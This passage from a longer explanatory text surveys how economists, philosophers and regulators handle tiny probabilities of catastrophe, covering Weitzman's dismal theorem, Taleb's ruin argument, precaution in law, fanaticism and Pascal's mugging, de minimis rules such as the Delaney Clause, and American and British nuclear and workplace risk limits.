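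Another difficulty, which Robert Pindyck raised in 2011, is that a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if marginal utility has an upper limit. Suppose that everybody dies if warming goes more than 3 units above its expected level. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 puts the chance of that at 2.3 per cent. A power law with α = 2 and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 2 units puts it at only 0.44 per cent. The power law gives a far higher chance of exceeding 20 units, but warming beyond 3 units causes no further deaths.

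### Weitzman's answer

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agreed that analysts can remove the infinity by bounding utility or truncating the tail. But the answer is then a large finite number whose size depends on where the analyst puts the bound. In the table above, when the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000, increasing λ from 100 to 10,000 raises spending from 0.5 to 33 per cent of consumption. Weitzman cared much more about this sensitivity than about the mathematics he had used to express it.

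Even with an upper limit on temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. Many models multiply output by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming and economists choose a to fit the damage expected from a few degrees. If warming of 3°C costs 2 per cent of output, the formula implies that 20°C would cost 48 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with Weitzman's belief that warming of 10 to 20°C would destroy the planet as we know it. So is the 59 per cent loss at 20°C implied by his preferred alternative, which multiplies output by e^(−aT²).

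Weitzman thought policy should lean towards the fat-tailed view even if the two views were equally credible. Suppose that λ is 1,000, and that one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 and another at 1 in 200. Society would pay 5 per cent of consumption if it trusted the first expert, 83 per cent if it trusted the second, and 72 per cent if it gave them equal weight.

Nordhaus relied partly on the chance to change course after learning more. Weitzman doubted that we would learn enough in time, because about 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after 100 years, and about 20 per cent after 1,000. If a warning came late, we might be able to do little except cool the planet artificially, which has its own risks.

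Nordhaus feared that the theorem would leave people anxious about an endless list of disasters. Weitzman listed half a dozen serious rivals to climate change, including pandemics, biotechnology and runaway computer systems, but thought climate change the most worrying. He put the chance of catastrophic warming within two centuries at 1 per cent, and said this was roughly 10,000 times the chance of an asteroid impact of a size that occurs once in a hundred million years, although his figures give 5,000. The comparison is sensible, but it relies on ordinary probabilities, and the theorem could not rank the two risks if both were infinitely bad.

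Nordhaus offers a practical test that works without the infinity. In his example, a regulator is deciding how far from a fault line people may build. The regulator first ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then repeats the analysis with a limit of one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the analysis still works, though the tail may matter a great deal. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200 to 400 to 1,000, there is no best policy. For climate change, the answer levels off once we fix λ and the damage from extreme heat, but we are so uncertain about both that the range of answers is still very wide. Weitzman himself wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis and to publish how much their results change with such assumptions.

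### Precaution in philosophy and law

Long before the dismal theorem, others had argued for giving the worst case special weight. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology could now destroy the conditions for human life. He concluded that we should listen to prophecies of doom more than to prophecies of bliss, and that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity.

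In 1992 governments adopted a mild form of this idea in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is weak precaution, which permits action before the evidence is complete. The condition that measures be cost-effective still allows costs and benefits to be compared. Strong precaution requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. A group of scientists and campaigners adopted a version of it in the Wingspread Statement of 1998.

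Drawing on John Rawls, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that four conditions must hold for it to be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule known as maximin. There must be no reliable probabilities, people must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options must carry the possibility of outcomes that people cannot accept, and the threats must be realistic. A gamble on a tenfold increase in wealth that might poison the world's oceans could meet all four conditions if nobody could estimate the odds. A new medicine with a known and tiny risk would fail the first condition.

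Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule than the Rio Declaration's, but for fewer cases. They require near-certainty about safety and put the burden of proof on those who propose an action, but only where the harm would be systemic and irreversible. Unlike Gardiner, who requires that the probabilities be unknown, they would also apply the rule to a precisely known risk of ruin.

### Whether repeated risks make ruin inevitable

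Taleb and colleagues first argue from repetition. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the overall chance reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 exposures and keeps rising towards certainty. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

This conclusion requires that the risk per exposure stay the same or fall only slowly. If the first exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total can never exceed

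(1/10,000) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/10,000.

In general, if every exposure carries a chance below 1, eventual ruin is certain only when the sum of the chances grows without limit.

| Chance of ruin, starting at 1 in 10,000 | After 10,000 exposures | After endlessly many |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 63% | 100% |
| Is 1/i of the first chance at exposure i | 0.1% | 100% |
| Falls by 1 per cent each time | 1% | 1% |
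| Halves each time | 0.02% | 0.02% |

In the second row, eventual ruin is mathematically certain, but the number of exposures needed for even a 50 per cent chance of it has about 3,000 digits. In practice, the risk is close to that in the last row.

The argument also assumes that repeated exposures to one technology are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a technology carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin at each use, and a 99 per cent chance that it carries none. However often people use it, the chance of ruin cannot exceed 1 per cent. After 10,000 uses without ruin, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 0.4 per cent.

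The argument is more convincing for innovation as a whole. People keep inventing new technologies, so new risks can arrive as old ones shrink. If a new technology appeared every year and each carried a total risk of 2 in 10,000, the chance of ruin would reach 63 per cent after 5,000 years. To avoid this, each generation of technology would have to be safer than the last. Repetition is therefore a reason to limit the total risk over time and to distrust anyone who defends a risk as small and taken only once, but not a reason to reject every such risk.

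### Whether ruin is infinitely bad

Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on repeated exposure to a risk. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any nonzero probability of ruin therefore carries an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

But humanity would not have lasted forever. Suppose natural disasters alone have a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending it each year, the probable upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the long survival of the genus *Homo*. Humanity would then last another 870,000 years on average, and an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing immediate ruin would reduce its expected survival by 87 years, a very large but finite loss. If the same action permanently reduced the natural risk by a tenth, for example by making it possible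 to deflect asteroids, it would add about 97,000 years.

Infinite harm also makes it impossible to compare risks, because a 1 in 100 chance of ruin would be as bad as a 1 in 10^30 chance. Taleb and colleagues avoid absurd results by treating some risks, such as everyday natural variation, as having a probability of practically zero. But any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity, so they need a separate, disputed rule that discounts small probabilities.

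One possible repair is to stop treating ruin as infinitely bad and instead give absolute priority to avoiding it. A government would choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and consider other costs and benefits only to break ties. This rule can rank risks, but it would let a difference of 1 in 10^30 in the chance of ruin outweigh millions of lives. If the government ignored differences that small, it would again be weighing the size of a risk against the costs of avoiding it.

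### Which risks count as systemic

Taleb and colleagues limit their argument to systemic and irreversible harm, which makes it easier to defend against these objections because it doesn't depend on infinity. When harm stays local, people can learn from it and others can help the victims, but neither is possible after the whole system has failed. Taleb and colleagues can therefore answer critics who say that precaution would stop anyone from crossing the road, because a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't cause everyone else to do the same.

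On this basis they exclude vaccination, and antibiotics as long as their use stays local. They also exclude nuclear power on a small scale. A meltdown can do great damage, but researchers have studied the risks thoroughly and the damage stays within a region, so they recommend careful cost-benefit analysis. They would invoke the precautionary principle if nuclear power grew large enough for its effects to become global. (Taleb discloses that the nuclear industry's main American association paid him for lectures in 2011.)

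They believe scientists can establish whether a risk is systemic by studying how harm would spread, without estimating its probability. This is plausible for a virus that passes from person to person, but it is harder to do when the disagreement is about whether the harm could spread at all.

### The dispute over modified crops

Taleb and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies to genetically modified crops. The plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then recall the new genes. By 2014 modified varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soybeans, so a hidden flaw could affect a large part of the food supply in the same year. They argue that ordinary plant breeding works by small steps and that a harmful variety dies out locally before it spreads, whereas moving a gene from a fish into a tomato skips that long period of testing.

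Many biologists reject the contrast. Genes also move between species in nature. In 2015 researchers reported that cultivated sweet potatoes, which people have eaten for thousands of years, contain bacterial genes. Conventional breeders have also used radiation and chemicals since the early twentieth century to produce thousands of varieties with random mutations. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though it described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers.

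Taleb and colleagues reply that natural gene transfers survived a long period of selection before they became common, whereas a company can plant a new variety across a continent within years. They add that knowing biology doesn't make someone an expert on rare events, just as building roulette tables doesn't make a carpenter an expert on the odds. They are right that a clean record proves little. Farmers have grown modified crops widely for about thirty years, and by the 3/n rule, thirty years without a disaster is compatible with a yearly chance of disaster of up to 10 per cent.

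The argument is weakest in its step from "widespread" to "ruin". In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the country's maize shared a trait that made it vulnerable. Breeders had used conventional methods, so the danger came from growing similar plants everywhere, which Taleb and colleagues also criticise. The failure was costly, but farmers had switched to other seed by the following year. Taleb and colleagues don't describe how a modified crop could do damage on the scale of extinction. They say that nobody can list all the ways a complex system might fail, which is true but applies to other inventions too. Ord and colleagues, who faced a similar problem with colliders, asked for at least a plausible mechanism.

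Weitzman also considered genetically modified crops and ranked their catastrophic risk well below that of climate change. He argued that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, and that plants bred for human purposes rarely do well in the wild. He mentioned "terminator genes", which would stop modified plants from reproducing, but no company has sold crops that contain them.

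Banning a crop can also do harm. Golden rice contains a gene that helps the body make vitamin A, and a lack of this vitamin can blind or kill young children. Taleb and colleagues answer that food producers can add vitamins in other ways, and that world hunger results mainly from bad policy. In 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit to grow golden rice commercially, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety. If there is a real chance that the rice leads to ruin, then under Taleb and colleagues' rule the harm to these children cannot count against a ban, however many children are harmed. Someone who thinks there is no such chance will think the ban does harm and prevents none.

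### When caution is also dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution often gives no clear guidance, because acting and not acting both carry risks. Phillips-Robins applies this to catastrophes. Research on new pathogens might help prevent the next pandemic or start it, missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

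Suppose the yearly chance of a terrible pandemic is 1 per cent, and research on dangerous viruses would reduce it by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent. If the research itself has a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of causing such a pandemic, banning it makes the world more dangerous. If that chance is 0.2 per cent, banning it makes the world safer. A rule against taking any risk of catastrophe forbids both allowing the research and banning it, so someone has to estimate these probabilities to choose between them.

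Taleb and colleagues criticise Sunstein for ignoring the difference between local harm and global ruin. Their objection answers Sunstein when only one of the options could end in ruin, but not when both could. In some of those cases, they recommend removing the source of a danger rather than adding a new intervention, because interventions have unforeseen effects. For climate change, that would favour burning less fuel over cooling the planet artificially. The rule is less helpful for pandemics, because the natural viruses already exist and the research is the intervention. Sunstein later defended a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

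### Cost-benefit analysis with written reasons

Phillips-Robins accepts that catastrophic risks are hard for cost-benefit analysis to handle but thinks that precaution handles them worse. If a heart drug would probably save thousands of lives but had a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious hidden defect that would harm millions, maximin would rule it out. But if the drug would save 5,000 lives and the defect would harm 5 million people, the expected number harmed would be only 50.

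Regulators could apply the precautionary principle only to risks above some level of plausibility, but they would then need probabilities to decide which risks qualify. Maximin sometimes can't guide a choice between policies, because none of them removes the worst case. For example, every plan for preventing pandemics leaves some chance of a terrible one. A looser rule, such as "take precautions", doesn't help a government decide which precautions to pay for or how much to spend.

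Gardiner's first condition was that no reliable probabilities exist, but Phillips-Robins doubts that policymakers ever face this situation. Following Milton Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had probabilities even when they deny it. Someone who takes the subway must think an attack unlikely, and a government that does nothing about a risk is also making a bet.

Bets on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either all yellow or all black are a problem for this argument. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, which suggests they put the chance of yellow below a third. Yet many of the same people would rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black", which suggests they put it above a third. No single probability fits both choices. Phillips-Robins could reply that such people are irrational, since an opponent can sometimes turn inconsistent bets into a certain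 loss. But even a consistent choice may reveal little. A government that spends nothing on a risk may believe the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and its inaction doesn't show whether it has good grounds for either belief.

Phillips-Robins, who also doesn't fully trust the numbers, proposed in 2022 that American agencies keep doing cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, including the tails, but also explain in words why a policy makes sense. He says agencies should be most careful when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, since a calculation that shows one small programme saving billions of lives probably contains an error. He also wants agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, so that they don't ignore risks merely because the probability falls below an arbitrary level.

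An agency's written reasons can include the valid points in the dismal theorem and the ruin argument, such as whether harm could spread everywhere, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the result depends on the assumed worst case. Written reasons can also mislead, because people find detailed stories of disaster more convincing than they should. Phillips-Robins gives no rule for what an agency should do when its calculation favours a policy but its written reasons do not.

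## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Under expected value theory, the rule behind cost-benefit analysis, small probabilities count, but only in proportion to their size. By this rule, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth is exactly as bad as eight certain deaths, so a government should give up exactly as much to remove that chance as it would to save eight lives. If the chance were a thousand times larger, removing it would be worth as much as saving 8,000 lives, and if it were a thousand times smaller, less than a hundredth as much as saving one.

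This modest result depends on a limit to the harm. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to eight expected deaths, which is fewer than nine certain deaths, but if the possible harm has no limit, the same chance can outweigh any number of certain deaths. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes a donor who can either save a thousand lives for certain or pay for research that has a 10^(−18) chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, yet its expected yield is a billion lives, a million times as many as the donor could save for certain.

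Fanaticism is the view that a chance of a large enough finite good is better than a certain good, however small the chance and however large the certain good. On this view, it is also better to accept a certain loss, however large, than to run a tiny risk of a sufficiently larger one.

Eight billion may not be the limit, because extinction would also prevent future lives. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a civilisation spread across space could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, then lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^30 lives. (Bostrom himself gives 10^20, which is less than his figures imply.)

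### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a fantastic reward. Bostrom published the case in 2009, building on a discussion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If you put the chance that he is honest at one in a quadrillion, his offer is worth a thousand happy days. If you think the chance is lower, he can promise more. The case is named after Pascal's argument for betting on God, but the mugger doesn't need to promise an infinite reward.

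A natural reply is that bigger promises are harder to believe. Suppose the chance that the person making the offer can deliver more than x days falls as x^(−α). If α is above 1, a tenfold larger promise is more than ten times less likely to be true, so raising the offer lowers its expected value, whereas if α is below 1, raising the offer increases it. Likewise, a fat-tailed loss with tail exponent α has a finite mean only if α is above 1. But nobody has shown that a reasonable person's doubts must grow quickly enough to put α above 1 for every possible promise.

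Kosonen's dialogue "Pascal's Hell" is a counterexample to the common argument that maximising expected value works out best in the long run. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss that will almost certainly land tails. If it does, everyone on Earth suffers for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. Pascal accepts because the prize for heads is so vast, and so condemns humanity to almost certain torture for the next billion years. The long-run argument fails here because heads is so unlikely that the gamble is never repeated enough times to work out.

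### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work. The devil then keeps making the same kind of offer.

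| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worthwhile, but a man who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory, their name for a fanatical one, ranks the last ticket above the first. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before, but does not rank the last above the first.

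Any transitive theory must be either reckless or timid. If a large enough payoff can always make up for a small drop in probability, a chain of improvements leads from a certain payoff to a much larger one at any probability above zero, however small. Transitivity then makes the final gamble better than the certain payoff, which is the reckless view. Expected value theory is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

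Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to accept for harms. Someone who is timid about harms might think a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, however large, is no worse than a 10.01 per cent chance of a much smaller one.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson (2020, *In defense of fanaticism*) accepts the reckless option. He begins with a similar chain of gambles, known as the continuum argument. He replies to the objection that fanaticism is absurd by arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. Barrett answers that his resistance to fanaticism grows the more he thinks about it.

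Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that nobody can affect. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains the idea with a distant planet. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that you can either create one happy life for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of creating 11. You don't know how many happy lives there are on the planet, and your gamble happens to succeed only if there are none.

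| Happy lives on the planet | Chance | Total with the certain life | Total with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 9% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | 3 | 2 |
| … | 9% each | … | … |
| 10 | 9% | 11 | 10 |

Either choice guarantees a total of at least one life. The gamble has a slightly better chance of reaching each higher total up to 11. The chance of at least six lives, for example, is 55 per cent with the gamble and 54 per cent without it. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance, a principle few decision theorists dispute. The same construction works for a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly more than a billion lives.

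Someone who prefers the certain life when they ignore the planet must prefer the gamble when they take it into account, even though they can't affect the planet. Wilkinson's version, which he calls the Egyptology Objection, uses ancient Egypt and follows an objection Derek Parfit made to a different theory. Wilkinson argues that if we reject fanaticism, the best use of our money today can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

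The Indology Objection goes further. Suppose you are uncertain how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and the answer is unrelated to whether your gamble will succeed. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble again dominates the certain good. Yet you know that you would choose the certain good if you studied the Indus Valley and learned the answer, whatever it was.

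### Why these arguments don't settle the matter

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) is not persuaded by the two arguments, because the general principles behind them also cause trouble for fanatics. He examines separability, the principle that things we can't affect should not change how we rank our options.

A full game is a series of coin tosses that ends with the first heads. It produces 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. A reduced game has the same chances but always produces one life fewer. A full game is clearly better than a reduced one. Separability then implies that a full game here and another in a distant galaxy are together better than two reduced games.

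Russell links the two reduced games with one extra coin. The coin determines which game produces a single life, and the other game then produces twice as many lives as a full game, minus one.

| First heads on toss | Two full games | One reduced game | The other reduced game | Two reduced games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

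Each reduced game still has a 1/2 chance of producing 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. But the two pairs of games always produce the same total, so neither pair can be better. If only the number of lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance can't both hold without exception.

The Indology Objection also applies to fanatics. A full game has an infinite expected yield, so they rank it above any number of lives that it could produce. If one life were added to every result, the improved game would plainly be better than the original. Yet whatever the improved game produced, a fanatic would then give up that result for a fresh chance at the original. Kosonen's essay describes how someone could exploit this. A fanatic would pay $50 in advance to avoid an offer that they would otherwise pay $100 to accept.

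Weaker versions of the principles, which cover only finite lists of outcomes or independent events, avoid these contradictions but still lead to fanaticism. The main question is whether to trust these weaker versions. One could trust them because infinite games break many good rules, or distrust them because a rule that fails in those games was never a good one. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

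### The case against anti-fanaticism

Tarsney argues against the opposite view, that it is irrational to give up a large enough certain good for a tiny chance of anything. He points out that real choices rarely involve a tiny probability on its own, and more often change a larger probability slightly. For example, a programme might lower the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. Both figures are well above any sensible cut-off for ignoring probabilities, and only the difference, one in a million, is small. Anyone who objects to fanaticism should therefore also object to giving up a great deal for such a small difference.

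But someone who acts on that broader objection can accept a series of apparent improvements that together achieve nothing or even do harm. Suppose a person would always rather save one life for certain than remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing any number of lives. A lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. A dealer offers to save one life whatever happens, on condition that a million people die if ticket 1 wins. The person accepts, then accepts the same deal for every other ticket. The deals save a million lives, but a million people will die whichever ticket wins, so there is no net gain. If each deal had put two million lives at risk, the result would have been a certain net loss of a million lives.

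Tarsney therefore argues that a rational person may be fanatical or not, and may also have no settled preference between some long shots and some certain goods. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), he adds that this freedom is narrower in practice, because people must very often rank options by expected value. As in the example of the distant planet, we are so uncertain about the rest of the world that the option with the higher expected value often has the better chance of reaching a given total, whatever total we consider. In sufficiently extreme cases, we may still choose either way. This is not much help to a regulator, since two agencies with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions and both be rational.

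### Putting a limit on utility

The most common way to avoid fanaticism is to put a limit on utility, the measure of how much an outcome counts in a decision. Suppose each further billion deaths counts half as much as the billion before. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is then as bad as about 1.4 certain deaths, compared with eight without the limit. Adding any number of future lives to the stakes hardly changes this figure.

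The drawback is that this scale leads to strange choices near its limit. It counts eight billion deaths as only 0.4 per cent worse than seven billion. A person who used it would therefore choose a gamble with a 99.6 per cent chance of losing all eight billion people over the certain loss of seven billion, even though the gamble raises the expected death toll by nearly a billion.

Barrett objects that a limit on utility also makes decisions depend on how much good already exists. If a world of ten billion people is close enough to the limit, adding 10^60 happy lives to it can count for less than a 10^(−18) chance of adding one life to a nearly empty world. A very high limit avoids this in ordinary cases, but it may still lead someone to pay the mugger.

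### Treating small probabilities as zero

The philosopher Bradley Monton takes another approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He keeps the enormous values but treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero, which is called discounting small probabilities. An advantage of this approach is that he can refuse to pay Pascal's mugger.

Ignoring very small probabilities requires a cut-off, and the proposals differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. That would exclude many risks that regulators take seriously, such as a reactor that an engineer estimates has a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down this year. Monton's cut-off of about one in two quadrillion would exclude hardly any real catastrophe, because the chance that a safety calculation contains an error is nearly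 always larger.

Any cut-off also creates a jump. With a cut-off of one in a million, a risk of killing eight billion people counts as about 8,000 expected deaths if its probability is just above the cut-off, and as none if it is just below. Whether a risk is ignored also depends on the unit of time. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is above the cut-off, but the same risk is about 1 in 1.2 million a month, which is below it.

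Whether a probability seems small enough to ignore can also depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills between 1 million and 2 million people, with every death toll in that range equally likely. Each exact toll has a chance of only about 1 in 100 million. A planner who ignored each toll because it was so improbable would ignore the entire epidemic.

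Tail discounting avoids this problem. The planner ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the very worst and the very best, up to a fixed total probability. The result then doesn't depend on how anyone describes the outcomes. But Barrett shows that the method can still give fanatical results. If there is already a 1 per cent chance of a wonderful future and research raises that chance by 10^(−18), the added probability falls outside the ignored tail, so the research's enormous expected value counts in full.

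Barrett is therefore most attracted to a version that discounts tiny probabilities of *making a difference*. This rules out the speculative research however likely a wonderful future is without it. Tarsney objects that we should care about how things turn out, not about our own part in it. Barrett doesn't claim that his version is free of difficulties, but he argues that fanatics face nearly identical ones, so the difficulties are no reason to become a fanatic.

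### Many small risks

Ignoring very small probabilities is most dangerous when many people do it. Suppose that a country permits 10,000 activities, each with an independent yearly chance of 1 in 2 million of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If the country ignores probabilities below one in a million, it ignores all of these risks. Yet together the activities have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster in a year, and a 39 per cent chance over a century. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year.

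A company could exploit the rule by dividing a project with a risk of 1 in 100,000 into twenty parts, each with a risk of 1 in 2 million.

Efforts to prevent a disaster raise the same problem. If a million people can each lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, each contribution is worth eight expected lives. Together they lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth eight million expected lives. If everyone ignores such small differences, nobody contributes. Kosonen calls this kind of conflict, between what each person should do and what all of them should do, an "Each-We dilemma".

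One remedy is to apply the cut-off to the total risk instead of to each risk, but this requires deciding whether the total covers a company, an industry or a country, and over how many years. A broad enough total will bring nearly any risk above the cut-off. Expected value theory doesn't have this problem, because 10,000 risks of half an expected death each add up to 5,000 expected deaths however they are grouped.

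### The Delaney Clause

American food law has tried both ignoring small risks and refusing to ignore any. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress applied the same rule to dyes in 1960. The rule applies however small the risk is, even if it is one cancer in a billion lifetimes.

De minimis rules treat any risk below a stated level as zero. A common threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration tried to apply such a rule to two dyes used in cosmetics. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. At those rates, if all 240 million Americans at the time had been exposed, the orange dye would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing a single cancer, and the red dye would have been expected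 to cause about 27. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled that Congress had allowed no exceptions.

Meanwhile chemists had learned to detect smaller and smaller traces, so the clause affected more products. It could also make food more dangerous. The National Research Council pointed out in 1987 that the clause kept new pesticides with a slight cancer risk off the market while older, riskier ones stayed in use. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for them instead.

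The clause still covers additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke permission for Red No. 3 in food, because the dye causes cancer in male rats. The agency also said the mechanism behind these cancers does not occur in humans.

A de minimis rule can also allow serious harm by ignoring small risks that add up across many people and many sources. An additive that gives each of 340 million people a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer causes about 340 cancers, and a thousand such additives would cause about 340,000.

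### A tiny, badly known chance of catastrophe

Suppose a technology could kill everyone, and the chance that it will is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a trillion. The average chance is about one in 2 million, nearly all of it from the higher figure. The positions differ on how many lives it would be worth giving up to remove this chance, or a far smaller one.

| Position | Chance of 1 in 2 million | Chance of 1 in 10^30 |
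|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with eight billion lives at stake | 4,000 | practically none |
| Limited utility, on the scale used above | about 720 | practically none |
| Discounting below one in a million | none | none |
| Fanaticism | any number, if enough future lives are at stake | any number, if enough future lives are at stake |
| Ruin as infinitely bad | any number | any number |

On Tarsney's permissive view, reason alone does not always settle the choice between these answers, though it often favours expected value. Better evidence about the probability would help with the first column, since a chance of one in a million would double the 4,000 and one in a trillion would reduce it to almost nothing. It would not help a fanatic who believes the stakes have no limit, because any chance above zero could still be enough.

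The claim that any nonzero probability of catastrophe counts can mean two things. It may mean that every chance counts in proportion to its size. A 1 in 10^30 chance of killing everyone is then too small to affect any decision, and nobody needs a special rule to exclude it. It may also mean that any chance of catastrophe overrides everything else, as in the ruin argument. That claim requires showing both that the chance is above zero and that the harm is infinite, or so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any other consideration.

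## How numerical safety limits are set, and what an uncertain tail does to them

Regulators who limit rare disasters almost always accept some chance that one will happen, so they have to choose a numerical limit. Some compared the risk with everyday dangers, and some started from accident records or cost-benefit analysis. One important British limit was based on what ministers had once been willing to tolerate.

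### American nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two health objectives so that living near a reactor would add very little to the dangers people already face. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. At US death rates of the time, this meant about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

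Checking these objectives requires a model of weather, evacuation and radiation doses, so NRC staff often use a simpler benchmark, a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year. NRC (1997) treats this as a subsidiary objective that stands in for the health objectives. If all of the roughly 94 American reactors were exactly at the benchmark, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century.

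The commission also proposed that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million per reactor-year. NRC staff concluded that this was stricter than either health objective. Even if every large release gave all the plant's neighbours fatal cancer, a one-in-a-million chance of release would create only half the cancer risk that the objective allows.

The health objectives concern the risk to an individual, so a plant beside a city can meet them as easily as a plant in a desert. They also leave out the loss of homes and land. Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed very few people, if any, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

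None of these figures is a legal maximum. The commissioners told their staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, according to the NRC record of the decision. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors. Applicants who use it propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear*. A fixed dose limit still applies to a standard set of design accidents, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Under that limit, nobody at the edge of the site should receive more than 25 rem in two hours, about 80 times what an American gets from natural sources in a year.

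### Tolerable risk in Britain

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either group. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

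HSE combined these rules because each has a weakness. A fixed limit protects everybody equally but can force regulators to plan for far-fetched worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. HSE also says society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely, which is close to the ruin argument.

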